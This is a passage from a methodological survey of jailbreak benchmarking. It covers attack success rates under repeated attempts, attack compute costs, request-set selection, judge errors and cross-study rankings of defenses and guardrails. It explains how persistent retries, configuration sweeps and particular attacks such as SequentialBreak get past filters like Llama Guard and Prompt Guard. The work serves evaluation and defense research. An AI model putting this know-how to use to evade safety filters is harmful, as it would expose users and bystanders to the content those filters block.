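The ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows, which a single success rate doesn't show. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the share of requests broken against the number of attempts. Running 1,000 attempts per request is expensive, so several researchers have tried to predict the success rate after many attempts from the results of the first few.

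*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fits the curve $-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$, where $N$ is the number of attempts, and uses it to forecast success from a tenth of the samples. Feng and colleagues explain where such a curve could come from. They assume that the chance of success varies over requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after many attempts then shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ is small when many requests have a chance close to zero, and in that case extra attempts help slowly. Given the success rate at $n$ attempts, the forecast for $N$ is

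$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For example, suppose an attack breaks 80% of requests in 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3. Making 1,000 attempts would roughly halve the unbroken share, from 20% to 10%, since $0.1^{0.3}$ is about 0.5. The forecast success rate is then about 90%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the repeated-attempt formula, was off by 12 points. If a request failed all 100 times, this method wrongly predicts that it will never succeed.

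Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is constant. In his model, the chances of success follow a different distribution, with fewer extremely resistant requests, and the exponent drifts as attempts increase. He fitted the model to results from up to 100 prompt variations and extrapolated to 10,000 on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The choice between the two models may matter little when forecasting to ten times as many attempts, but small differences in the exponent matter more over longer ranges. Neither model covers attacks such as PAIR, in which each attempt builds on the last, because both assume that attempts are independent.

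The judge's errors also affect the forecast. If the judge has even a small chance, on every request, of wrongly counting a response as a successful jailbreak, the measured success rate will eventually climb to 100% as attempts increase, however safe the model is. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* similarly notes that a lower false positive rate would allow a more accurate test of the fitted curve.

Biroli also distinguishes between two ways to make 100 attempts. An attacker can try 100 variations of a prompt and get one response to each, or try one variation and get 100 responses. Suppose half of all variations have a 10% chance of success per response and the other half never work. Trying 100 variations once each would succeed 99% of the time, while trying a single variation 100 times would succeed only about half the time, because the attacker might have picked one that never works. If a paper reports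 only "100 attempts", readers can't tell which method it used, and that choice can double the score.

### Why equal response counts aren't equal costs

Giving every attack the same number of responses seems fair, but some attacks do most of their work before the target model writes anything. Beyer and colleagues estimated how much computation one step of prompt optimization takes, measured in responses of 256 tokens:

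| Attack | Cost of one optimization step, in responses |
|---|---|
| PAIR | 35 |
| BEAST (builds a suffix token by token) | 45 |
| GCG | 92 |
| AutoDAN | 322 |
| REINFORCE-GCG (GCG guided by a judge's scores) | 392 |

Running GCG for 250 steps to prepare one prompt took about as much computation as generating 23,000 responses. This matters for the comparison between Generation Exploitation and GCG, in which Generation Exploitation had 392 times as many responses but GCG's 500 steps almost certainly used far more computation. The comparison would shift toward GCG if both attacks had the same number of responses, and toward Generation Exploitation if both used the same amount of computation.

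The right measure depends on what limits the attacker. Someone attacking an open model on their own hardware is limited by computation. Someone who prepares prompts on an open model and sends them to a commercial chatbot may care more about the number of messages, since a company can limit or ban an account that sends hundreds of harmful requests. Some attacks also require additional calls to helper models, such as the rewriting attack in Nguyen and colleagues' study, which calls a model to rephrase each prompt and check for refusals.

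Beyer and colleagues found that moving some computation from optimization to sampling, while keeping the total the same, raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. One reason is that only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced prompts that worked better than the ones they started with. An attack's success can therefore seem to come from its search method when much of it comes from making many attempts.

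### Trying every configuration

Running an attack with several different settings can also add attempts that go uncounted. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran two attacks in many configurations on 100 HarmBench requests. For PAIR, they combined three instruction templates with one, two or three rounds of revision. For bijection learning, which teaches the target a letter code inside the prompt, they tried 36 combinations of settings. The last column of the table shows Union Coverage, their term for the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded.

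| Attack and target | Average configuration | Best configuration | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3 0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

Together, the attack configurations succeed on 18 to 33 percentage points more requests than the best single configuration. Maple and colleagues conclude that the configurations are complementary and that a model defended only against the best one will remain vulnerable on many requests.

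Part of this gap must come from the extra attempts. Union Coverage is a best-of-K score that uses different configurations instead of repeated responses, and Maple and colleagues don't compare it with running the best configuration an equal number of times. PAIR's three templates scored 53%, 55% and 69% on Mistral 7B after three rounds. If their successes were independent, the three together would reach 93%. The observed figure is 88%, so the templates tend to break the same requests. The developer's problem is real either way, but the figures don't show that varying the configuration works better than repeating the best one.

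The judge rejected all 2,400 responses from 24 of the 36 bijection learning configurations on Qwen3 0.6B, so accumulated judge errors are a smaller worry here than they might seem. The judge may still have made mistakes on the configurations that produced more readable answers.

Maple and colleagues also propose a Variant Sensitivity Measure, which shows how far the best configuration stands above the average:

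$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

VSM is 0.43 for PAIR on Mistral 7B and 0.80 for bijection learning. A high VSM is a sign that an attack's headline figure isn't typical, but VSM is a poor basis for comparing attacks because it depends on which settings the researchers include. Adding ten settings that never work would raise an attack's VSM without changing the attack.

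### What a persistent attacker can do

Feng and colleagues make a good case that best-of-K scores with a large K measure real risk better than one-shot scores do. Real attackers can automate their attempts and keep going after a refusal, and one harmful answer may be all they need. For example, a model that refuses 99 times out of 100 isn't safe against someone who asks 400 times.

This argument supports using best-of-K for every method in a comparison, but not comparing one attack's best-of-392 score with another's one-shot score. It also doesn't settle which K to use, and that choice can change the ranking, as it does for Best-of-N and ADV-LLM. The most informative comparison would test each attack and the unchanged request over the same range of K, and report computation as well as the number of responses.

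Best-of-K scoring also assumes that the attacker can recognize which answer worked. Recognizing a successful insulting poem is easy, but recognizing correct technical instructions is much harder for an attacker who doesn't understand them. Generation Exploitation partly addresses this by having a scoring model choose one response before the judge sees it. When Chouldechova and colleagues compared this rule with letting the judge examine every response, the success rate was only modestly lower with the scoring model. But the scoring model was trained in the same way as the judge, on similar data, so the two probably make similar mistakes. An attacker with 392 responses and no reliable judge could succeed less often than the score indicates.

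A developer who wants prompts that reliably expose a weakness might instead count a request only if all $K$ attempts succeed, which has probability $p^K$. With two attempts, attack A in the invented example would keep its 40%, while attack B would fall from 10% to 1%. In 2026 tests of Best-of-N, PAIR and two other attacks on five open models, a strict rule of this kind lowered measured success by as much as 30 percentage points. The drop disappeared when the judge ran at a temperature of zero, so it came from the judge changing its verdict when asked again. Some of the original successes had depended on asking the judge only once.

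## How the choice of harmful requests changes the ranking

The ranking of attacks can also change when researchers test them on different requests, even if the attempt budget, target model and judge stay the same. Some requests in a set may be harmless, so models answer them without any attack. One set may contain more requests on topics where a particular attack works well. If the set is small, the weaker attack may score higher by chance.

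### Requests that models answer anyway

Chouldechova and colleagues, who had re-run the no-attack baseline from the large study of 17 attacks, also reviewed that study's 160 requests. The study's researchers had written ten requests for each of 16 categories taken from AI companies' usage policies. With no attack, they reported success rates from 31% on Llama 2 7B to 52% on Vicuna 7B. In a few categories, such as adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%.

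Rates that high may reflect the choice of requests rather than very unsafe models. One request asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. A model can answer both without violating any reasonable interpretation of the policies.

The team then compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly violate the policy for one request, clearly would not for two, and was borderline for the other seven. Many are phrased as questions about whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign materials, without naming a campaign. Llama 3 simply asked for more details in three cases and refused the one request that was a clear violation. The original study reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Chouldechova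 and colleagues consider misleading.

Harmless requests don't necessarily change the order of attacks. Suppose 40 of 100 requests are harmless and the model always answers them. Two attacks that work on 60% and 50% of the other requests will score 76% and 70%, so the better attack still leads, by a smaller gap. Now suppose the better attack puts every request into a code, which makes the model refuse or botch half of the harmless ones. Its score falls to 56%, and it ranks second. This could happen in practice, because Souly and colleagues found that some attacks make a model's answers worse even on harmless exam questions.

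Huang and colleagues tried to remove such requests when they built GuidedBench. They started with 1,823 questions from six datasets, reviewed about 18,000 responses, and found four common defects. In terms of the chatbot that must not explain baking, they are:

- The model answers the question without an attack.
- The question comes wrapped in a story or another language, so it already contains part of an attack.
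- The question is harmful only because of a word like "illegally". "How do I illegally bake a cake?" has the same answer without that word.
- The question is too vague to score, such as "How do I use a kitchen to make food?"

The benchmark has 200 questions selected from a larger pool, most of them rewritten. The main set has 180 questions that the chosen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all refused. The other 20 cover topics such as financial advice, and each is scored only for models that refuse it.

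This filter keeps the success rate without an attack close to zero, but it makes the benchmark depend on the models and policies of its time. Souly and colleagues raise the same concern about StrongREJECT, whose requests they also checked against models then available, noting that OpenAI had recently dropped its ban on military uses.

### A different mix of topics

AutoDAN narrowly beats SCAV in GuidedBench's overall ranking, but their order depends on the topic. On harmful monetary activities, such as fraud, AutoDAN leads 70.21 to 50.49 in the published table. On disinformation, SCAV leads 27.78 to 13.61.

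Those figures show which attack leads on each topic, but they don't seem to be true percentages. The copyright topic has four questions, which gives 20 responses across five target models. Each checklist has at most six points, so the lowest possible average above zero is one-sixth divided by 20, or 0.83%, yet one attack is listed at 0.56%. The numbers make sense if Huang and colleagues divided each topic's total score by 12, the average number of questions per topic, instead of by the number of questions in that topic.

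Undoing that division gives the first and last rows of the next table. The rows between them, which are not from the paper, show how the two attacks would score on hypothetical mixes of the two topics.

| Behavior set | AutoDAN | SCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary activities only (27 questions) | 31.2% | 22.4% |
| 80% monetary, 20% disinformation | 28.6% | 25.4% |
| Half of each | 24.7% | 29.7% |
| 20% monetary, 80% disinformation | 20.8% | 34.1% |
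| Disinformation only (9 questions) | 18.1% | 37.0% |

AutoDAN wins if more than about 68% of the requests concern money, and SCAV wins otherwise. The published figures would give the same winners as this threshold in the 80/20 and 20/80 mixes, but would put AutoDAN ahead instead of SCAV in the even mix.

SCAV's lead on disinformation comes from only nine questions, each run on two Llama models, so it could be luck. A similar reversal appears between GPTFuzzer and PAIR, which both ran on all five targets. GPTFuzzer beats PAIR on 14 of the 15 main topics but loses on disinformation, 21% to 33%, though that result comes from the same nine questions.

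The correction also changes which topics look easiest to attack. Monetary activities rank first in the published table, largely because that topic has the most questions, but seventh after rescaling.

Huang and colleagues also estimated that, with their checklists, the topic accounts for 14% of the variation in scores and the target model for 23%. With the other five scoring methods, the topic accounts for between 2% and 9%. These figures don't show how often a new mix of topics would reorder the attacks, because a topic that is easier for every attack adds to the variation without changing the ranking.

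### Too few requests

If researchers draw $n$ requests at random and an attack succeeds on a share $\hat{p}$ of them, the usual 95% interval extends on each side of $\hat{p}$ by about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

An attack that succeeds on 25 of 50 requests has a measured success rate of 50%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%, a margin of about 14 percentage points either way. The table shows the margin at a 50% success rate for several behavior sets.

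| Requests | Where researchers used this number | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Nguyen and colleagues' experiments | ±13.9 points |
| 100 | JailbreakBench | ±9.8 points |
| 200 | GuidedBench | ±6.9 points |
| 313 | StrongREJECT | ±5.5 points |
| 400 | HarmBench (text only) | ±4.9 points |

The margin of error is smaller when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. Running the same 50 requests on three models leaves a larger margin than running 150 different requests would, because a request that is hard to get past one model is often hard to get past the others.

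The difference between two attacks' success rates is harder to measure than either rate alone. Suppose the true rates are 55% and 45%. If researchers tested each attack on a separate random sample, they would need about 390 requests per attack to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual sets of 100 to 500 requests are too small for reliable comparisons. Many researchers use only part of a set, sometimes as few as 40 or 50 requests, and often don't explain how they chose them. This saves computation at first, but later teams have to re-run the older attacks on their own selection to compare them fairly.

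Two selections of requests from the same pool can have quite different success rates even without an attack. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), researchers tested GCG and AutoDAN on 100 requests each from a pool that combined JailbreakBench and HarmBench, but the two selections weren't identical. Without any attack, the success rate was 11% on GCG's requests and 5% on AutoDAN's. The researchers therefore warn readers to compare each attack with its own baseline, not with the other attacks.

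Near-duplicate requests make a set effectively smaller. If 50 requests are really 25 pairs that always succeed or fail together, the margin of error grows from 14 points to about 20. Duplicates also give one topic extra weight. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, an older set, ask for instructions for making a bomb. *The AI Safety Illusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that more than 11% of AdvBench's entries have a near-duplicate, with a similarity score above 0.99. Huang and colleagues found that most of the 37 papers they surveyed still used AdvBench, and they suspect that researchers keep choosing it so they can compare their numbers with those in earlier papers.

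Researchers still have good reasons to use small sets. Attacks such as GCG take so much computation per request that many university groups could not run them on thousands of requests. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that 50 requests can be enough when the effect is large. If one attack succeeds on 45 of 50 requests and another on 5, the sample is big enough to show which did better. Small sets are a problem mainly when a paper ranks attacks whose success rates are 5 or 10 percentage points apart.

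### Comparing attacks on the same requests

Most studies run every attack on the same requests, and this makes small sets more informative than the margins above suggest. Suppose attack A succeeds on 50 of 100 requests and attack B on 40. A test that treats these as two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.16. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the attacks were equally good.) But this test ignores which requests each attack succeeded on. Here are two ways the same totals could arise:

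| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 38 | 20 |
| Only A succeeds | 12 | 30 |
| Only B succeeds | 2 | 20 |
| Neither succeeds | 48 | 30 |
| p-value of a paired test | 0.013 | 0.20 |

A paired test, such as McNemar's, looks only at the requests on which the attacks had different results. If the attacks were equally good, each of these requests would be equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. When $b$ of them favor the leading attack and $c$ favor the other, the p-value is

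$$p = 2\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

In case 1, A wins 12 of the 14 requests where the results differ, which would rarely happen by chance. In case 2, it wins 30 of 50, which could easily happen by chance. Case 1 is probably closer to what happens in practice, because some requests are hard for almost any attack and others are easy. A paired test removes that shared difficulty from the comparison.

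The choice of test could matter for one of Beyer and colleagues' own examples. They re-examined OpenAI's claim that its model o1 was better than its rivals both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Reading the numbers off a published chart, they estimated that o1 had correctly answered 232 of 250 harmless prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 222. A test for separate samples gave a p-value of 0.12, so they concluded that the public datasets alone couldn't support the claim. (They consider it well supported by OpenAI's larger internal datasets.)

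Both models received the same 250 prompts, though. If Claude also failed on at least 13 of the 18 prompts that o1 got wrong, a paired test would give a p-value below 0.05. Readers can't work out this overlap from the totals, so papers should publish the result for each prompt.

Requests on which every attack has the same result can't affect the order of the attacks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies this idea to rankings of models, using responses from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. The researchers removed items that had no answers or the same result for every model, which left 5,067 of 5,255, then estimated how difficult each remaining item was and how well it separated the models. A study that compares only five or ten attacks will probably have a much larger share of requests on which every attack has the same result.

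### Removing requests that are hard to judge

Some researchers choose requests by how well automated judges can score the responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the human-labeled audit in which judges often did little better than chance, built a smaller set called ReliableBench this way. It ranked its 100 HarmBench requests by the judges' average accuracy on each and kept the 41 easiest to judge. Average accuracy rose to 70%, from 57% according to the paper's text or 53% according to a figure caption.

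Some of that gain probably comes from the selection itself. Even if every request were equally hard to judge, accuracy would vary by chance, and the 41 requests that happened to score highest would look better than the rest. A fair test would choose the requests using one set of responses and measure accuracy on another. However, the researchers found that average accuracy fell fairly steadily across models and attacks as they added harder requests, which suggests that part of the difference is real.

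A more basic objection is that dropping requests changes what the benchmark measures. The researchers suggest that subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence, and they warn that evaluations may already favor harms that judges recognize easily. ReliableBench could strengthen this bias by dropping requests that are hard to judge. An attack that is good at getting propaganda out of a model would lose the requests on which it performs best, and its rank would fall even though it is no less dangerous.

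In GuidedBench, for example, removing the nine disinformation questions would widen AutoDAN's overall lead over SCAV from 3.3 points to 4.4. ReliableBench also has only 41 requests, so the margin of error at a 50% success rate is about 15 points. ReliableBench is a reasonable choice for someone who can't afford human labels and only wants to know about the kinds of harm it covers. For a general ranking, it would be better to keep the hard requests and have people label the responses to them.

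### Changing only the requests

The cleanest way to measure the effect of the requests would be to run the same attacks on two sets of requests, with the same target models, number of attempts and judge. Few published experiments do this. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, reversed rankings by changing the scoring method and the number of attempts, but they did not vary the requests.

Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *ClearHarm*, provide some evidence that the choice of requests affects how successful attacks are. They built a set of unambiguously harmful questions, including ones about chemical and biological weapons. Attacks were less successful on this set than on StrongREJECT and two other sets, though lower success alone doesn't change a ranking.

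The closest thing to a controlled test of the ranking is the GuidedBench experiment in which Huang and colleagues added the checklist points to each request. The attacks, targets and underlying goals stayed the same, while the requests became two to six times longer. Their published averages for ten attacks make it possible to compare the rankings before and after, one judge at a time:

| Scoring method | Spearman correlation between the two rankings |
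|---|---|
| HarmBench prompt | 0.73 |
| GuidedBench checklist | 0.80 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.86 |
| PAIR's judge | 0.98 |

For comparison, switching between these four judges on the original requests gave correlations from 0.46 to 0.98. Rewording the requests therefore changed the ranking of attacks noticeably, but less than switching between the two least correlated judges did.

The ranking changes partly because long requests affect some attacks more than others. PAIR rewrites the request anyway, so extra length hardly affects it. DRA's disguised prompts get longer as the request does, which makes the target model more likely to lose track of the question. DRA fell from fifth place to eighth under the checklist.

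This experiment changed the wording of the requests but not their topics, and it covers only one benchmark. Researchers have tested the choice of judge much more thoroughly, in several studies that scored the same responses in different ways. They still know little about how much a ranking would change if someone replaced HarmBench's requests with StrongREJECT's and changed nothing else.

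## Whether rankings of defenses and models are stable

Researchers who rank defenses face all the choices described so far, and they must also decide which attacks to run, whether to adapt those attacks to each defense, and how heavily to penalize a defense for refusing harmless requests.

There is also much less evidence about defenses than about attacks. Four comparisons report results for several defenses under the same conditions. None of them checks its ranking of defenses against one based on human judgments, as Souly and colleagues did for attacks, and only one reports the ranking under several judges.

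| Study | Defenses | Attacks | Target models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 8 | 16 | 9 |
| Shen and colleagues | 9 | 20 | 49 |
| Xu and colleagues | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| Luo and Han | 11 | 5 | 2 |

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the large study of 17 attacks whose requests Chouldechova and colleagues criticized. It tested 16 of those attacks against defenses. Shen and colleagues built 12 defenses for PandaBench but ran nine. Xu and colleagues used two of Security Cube's ten target models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) started with 19 attacks and 15 defenses but narrowed both lists before testing them against each other.

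### What counts as stopping an attack

*SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) evaluates guardrails, which are filters that screen prompts or responses without changing the model. It measures both the attack success rate (ASR) and the share of attacks that get past the guardrail (the pass rate), which can rank two guardrails differently. Suppose guardrail A lets through 30 of 100 attacks, but the model refuses 25 of those, so 5 succeed. Guardrail B lets through only 20, but the model answers 15 of them. B is better by pass rate (20% against 30%), but A is better by ASR (5% against 15%). According to Luo and Han, the paper tested nine guardrails against nine attacks and found that none was best overall.

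Xu's team and Luo and Han also report the percentage by which a defense reduces each attack's ASR, averaged over attacks. A defense that lowers an attack's ASR from 80% to 20% scores 75% on that attack. The average gives every attack equal weight, however often it succeeds without the defense. For example, when Luo and Han attacked the undefended GPT-5.4-mini with 200 requests, one attack succeeded on 148 and another on only 4. A defense that blocked only those 4 successes would get the same average as one that blocked only the 148.

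### Which attacks are in the test

Chu and colleagues' results show how much the choice of attacks matters. Seven of their 16 attacks are well-known handwritten jailbreak prompts or start from such prompts. The other nine include translation, gradient-based suffixes and attacks such as PAIR that generate a new prompt for each request. The table shows the average of the published ASRs for each group.

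| Defense | All 16 attacks | 7 based on known prompts | Other 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 60% | 45% |
| Prompt Guard | 20% | under 1% | 36% |
| Erase-and-check | 21% | 6% | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 21% | 23% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 32% | 33% | 31% |
| Llama Guard | 34% | 32% | 35% |
| Self-Reminder | 45% | 53% | 39% |
| Perplexity filter | 47% | 60% | 36% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 50% | 58% | 44% |

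Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta that looks for jailbreak prompts, ranks first of the eight defenses against the known prompts and fifth against the other attacks. Chu and colleagues explain that attacks built from the same few prompts are easy to detect because they resemble one another. The perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds very improbable, does nothing against the known prompts but is the best defense against GCG's strings of odd characters. The rankings of the defenses against the two groups of attacks have a Spearman correlation of 0.57.

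All these figures include the study's barely harmful requests, so a filter that correctly lets one of them through would be penalized for it.

Luo and Han tried to choose attacks more systematically. They sorted 19 attacks into five groups, gave every attack in a group the same number of responses, and picked the most successful ones as representatives. They dropped one group, fixed personas, because it did worse than plain requests on newer models. The next table shows the ASRs of the five remaining attacks on Vicuna. In these tests, WildGuard, another safety classifier, screens prompts, and Llama Guard 3 screens responses.

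| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard 2 | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive (template plus a searched suffix) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| DSN (gradient-based suffix) | 93% | 1% | 60% | 3% | 13% |
| Refusal suppression (template) | 94% | 94% | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| SequentialBreak (hides the request in a series of prompts) | 100% | 100% | 57% | 23% | 97% |
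| ReNeLLM (hides the request in another task) | 91% | 94% | 94% | 60% | 39% |

Averaged over these attacks and two target models, WildGuard comes first with an 80% reduction in ASR, and Llama Guard 3 comes fifth with 67%. But nearly all of Llama Guard's deficit comes from SequentialBreak, one of the five attacks. Without it, Llama Guard 3 comes first with 83%, ahead of WildGuard with 81%, based on the published figures.

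PandaBench shows a similar reversal between two defenses. Paraphrase has a helper model reword the prompt before the target sees it, while Self-Reminder adds safety instructions to the prompt. With GPT-4o as judge, Paraphrase cuts RandomSearch's success rate from 35% to 5%, while Self-Reminder only cuts it to 26%. (The 24% average given earlier for RandomSearch appears to include the runs with defenses.) But an attack that puts the request in the future tense succeeds 4% of the time against Self-Reminder and 11% against Paraphrase. A plausible reason is that rewording can break a carefully chosen suffix but probably won't remove a meaning already expressed in ordinary words.

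Hidden State Guard, a filter that classifies prompts by a model's internal activations, blocks nearly all otherwise successful attempts from most attacks in Security Cube. But on the model Mistral 7B, it blocks only 20% of those from the translation attack MultiJail, the lowest share among the five defenses.

These studies mostly measure how well defenses stop existing attacks. Luo and Han chose their attacks by testing them on undefended models, and acknowledge that this may miss attacks designed for particular defenses. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defenses with near-zero published attack success rates failed against attacks adapted to them. A high rank in any of the tables above is therefore weak evidence that a defense would withstand an attacker who knows about it.

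### Self-Reminder in four studies

All four comparisons test Self-Reminder and include some version of the same 2024 attack by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, which combines a template with a suffix found by random search. The studies call this attack LAA, RandomSearch, LLM-Adaptive and Adaptive. The table gives the percentage by which Self-Reminder reduced ASR, calculated from the published figures.

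| Study and target models | All attacks | Random-search attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues, nine models | 12% | 9% |
| Shen and colleagues, 49 models | about 50% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 31% | 16% |
| Xu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 91% | 96% |
| Luo and Han, Vicuna 7B | 10% | 0% |
| Luo and Han, GPT-3.5 | 26% | 4% |

These studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole range to one cause. They used different requests and judges. Luo and Han also allowed each attack 5 to 80 responses per request and counted it as successful if any response worked. The first two rows compare average ASRs with and without the defense, while the others average each attack's reduction.

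The contrast between Mistral and Llama 3 is more informative because it comes from a single study. On Mistral, Self-Reminder has the lowest average of the five defenses. On Llama 3, it comes second with 91%, just behind Hidden State Guard at 92%. Xu and colleagues suggest that a reminder has less effect on a model with weaker safety training. The other four defenses keep the same order on both models, with Hidden State Guard first, then CircuitBreaker (which fine-tunes the target), Llama Guard and Aligner (which rewrites responses). Self-Reminder's move alone lowers the correlation between the two rankings to 0.4.

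Luo and Han's results are more stable. They tested 12 single-defense setups, counting WildGuard twice because it can screen either prompts or responses. The rankings on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 correlate at 0.92, and six guard models take the top six places on both. Most changes in order are among defenses that barely work.

They also recommended three combinations of defenses and tested them on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 200 HarmBench requests. The three combinations kept the same order on both models, although the top two were only 0.2 percentage points apart on Gemini. This is a useful check because few of the requests had appeared in the earlier tests, but it covers only three combinations, which share several components.

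### How attempts affect prompt and response filters

The attempt budget can reorder defenses as well as attacks. One run of SequentialBreak in Luo and Han's study tries three templates, and the full budget allows 12 runs. The results on Vicuna were:

| Filter | Average success per run | Success within 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (screens prompts) | 25% | 57% |
| WildGuard (screens responses) | 16% | 65% |

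WildGuard is better against an attacker who makes one run, and Prompt Guard is better against one who makes 12.

One likely reason is that SequentialBreak's prompts are fixed. A prompt filter that blocks a prompt once will normally block it again, so repeating the prompt doesn't help the attacker. A response filter sees a new response each time, so it has more chances to miss a harmful one. Attackers who can keep rewriting the prompt would weaken the prompt filter's advantage.

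The budget can also hide a partial benefit. Combining two defenses that change the prompt, Self-Reminder and a set of example refusals, lowered the Adaptive attack's average success per response on Vicuna from 83% to 51%. With 15 responses, the attack succeeded on every request with or without the defenses. A best-of-15 score would make the combination look useless, even though an attacker with one try would fail much more often.

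### Judging defended responses

Shen and colleagues scored all nine of their defenses with four judges. The table shows the average ASR over their target models.

| Defense | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Refusal-phrase rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 4% | 2% | 1% | 68% |
| Semantic SmoothLLM | 5% | 4% | 2% | 69% |
| Self-Defense | 5% | 4% | 2% | 19% |
| Goal Priority | 6% | 4% | 2% | 32% |
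| Self-Reminder | 6% | 4% | 2% | 33% |
| SmoothLLM | 9% | 6% | 4% | 47% |
| Example refusals | 10% | 7% | 4% | 36% |
| RPO (an optimized suffix) | 11% | 7% | 4% | 43% |
| Perplexity filter | 12% | 9% | 6% | 43% |
| No defense | 12% | 9% | 5% | 45% |

The three language models produce very similar rankings. If we break ties by the order in the published charts, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 rank the nine defenses identically, and GPT-4o's ranking has a correlation of 0.87 with Llama 3.3's. All three used the same judging prompt, so we can't tell from these results whether the order would hold under a different definition of success.

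The rankings from the refusal-phrase rule and GPT-4o have a correlation of −0.15. Paraphrase is the best defense according to all three language-model judges, but it looks much worse than no defense under the rule. In an extreme example, the attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 0% with or without Paraphrase according to the language-model judges, but 17% without it and 51% with it according to the rule.

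If the true rate is close to zero in both cases, nearly every success the rule counts is a false positive. Shen and colleagues don't explain the increase, but the rewording may remove whatever made the prompt sound harmful. The target would then give a harmless answer instead of an apology, and the rule would count that answer as a successful jailbreak.

A defense can also benefit from judge errors, because a change in the style of responses can make a judge miss successful attacks. A defense that adds warnings to responses might therefore rank above one that stops more attacks. Defenses that prompt the model to be careful or rewrite its responses could plausibly have this effect.

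*A Coin Flip for Safety*, the largest human-labeled audit of judges, tested no defenses but expected them to change responses in ways that would make judging harder. Among the comparisons here, only Luo and Han checked judges against human labels on defended responses, and their results seem to suggest the opposite. The HarmBench classifier matched the human labels on 90% of responses from defended models and 82% of those from undefended ones. Three other judges also did better on the defended responses.

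But the two samples weren't equally difficult. Luo and Han labeled 50 responses from each of ten experiments, and they chose four of the experiments because many of the automated labels looked questionable. The published accuracies are consistent with a split of 150 defended and 350 undefended responses, so all four difficult experiments were probably in the undefended group. The defended group may also contain many of the filters' fixed refusal messages, which are easy to judge. Luo and Han don't report error rates for each defense, so their check can't show whether the judge is biased toward some defenses.

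### Counting harmless requests

The comparisons also differ in how they treat harmless requests. Chu and colleagues rank defenses only by their results on harmful requests. Xu and colleagues test whether defended models still do well on ordinary tasks such as arithmetic and logic, where Aligner caused the clearest loss. A filter that blocks harmless questions about household chemicals could still pass that test, because arithmetic problems don't resemble harmful requests.

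Luo and Han used two measures for their recommended combinations. AlpacaEval has a language model compare responses to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model. XSTest, as they use it, consists of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the score is the share refused. On GPT-5.4-mini, which refused none of these prompts without a defense, the results were:

| Combination | Change in AlpacaEval score | XSTest prompts refused |
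|---|---|---|
| Two prompt filters, Self-Reminder and three response filters | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| Two prompt filters and two response filters | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, both on prompts | −6.3% | 1.2% |

The last combination is the worst for harmless users by one measure and the best by the other. The same happened on Gemini. Which measure matters more depends on how often users ask borderline questions. A general writing assistant may rarely receive them, while a medical or security chatbot may receive them all day.

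Which defense is best can also depend on how much harm to ordinary use an operator accepts. WildGuard, applied to prompts, stopped more attacks than any other single defense but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 9.6% on average. A limit of 5% excludes WildGuard and makes Llama Guard 3, with a loss of 4.1%, the best remaining option. Luo and Han considered a fixed limit but decided that any number would be hard to justify, since AlpacaEval measures only relative quality. They instead kept the highest-scoring defenses of each type and excluded the rest before running any attacks against them.

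### Rankings of models

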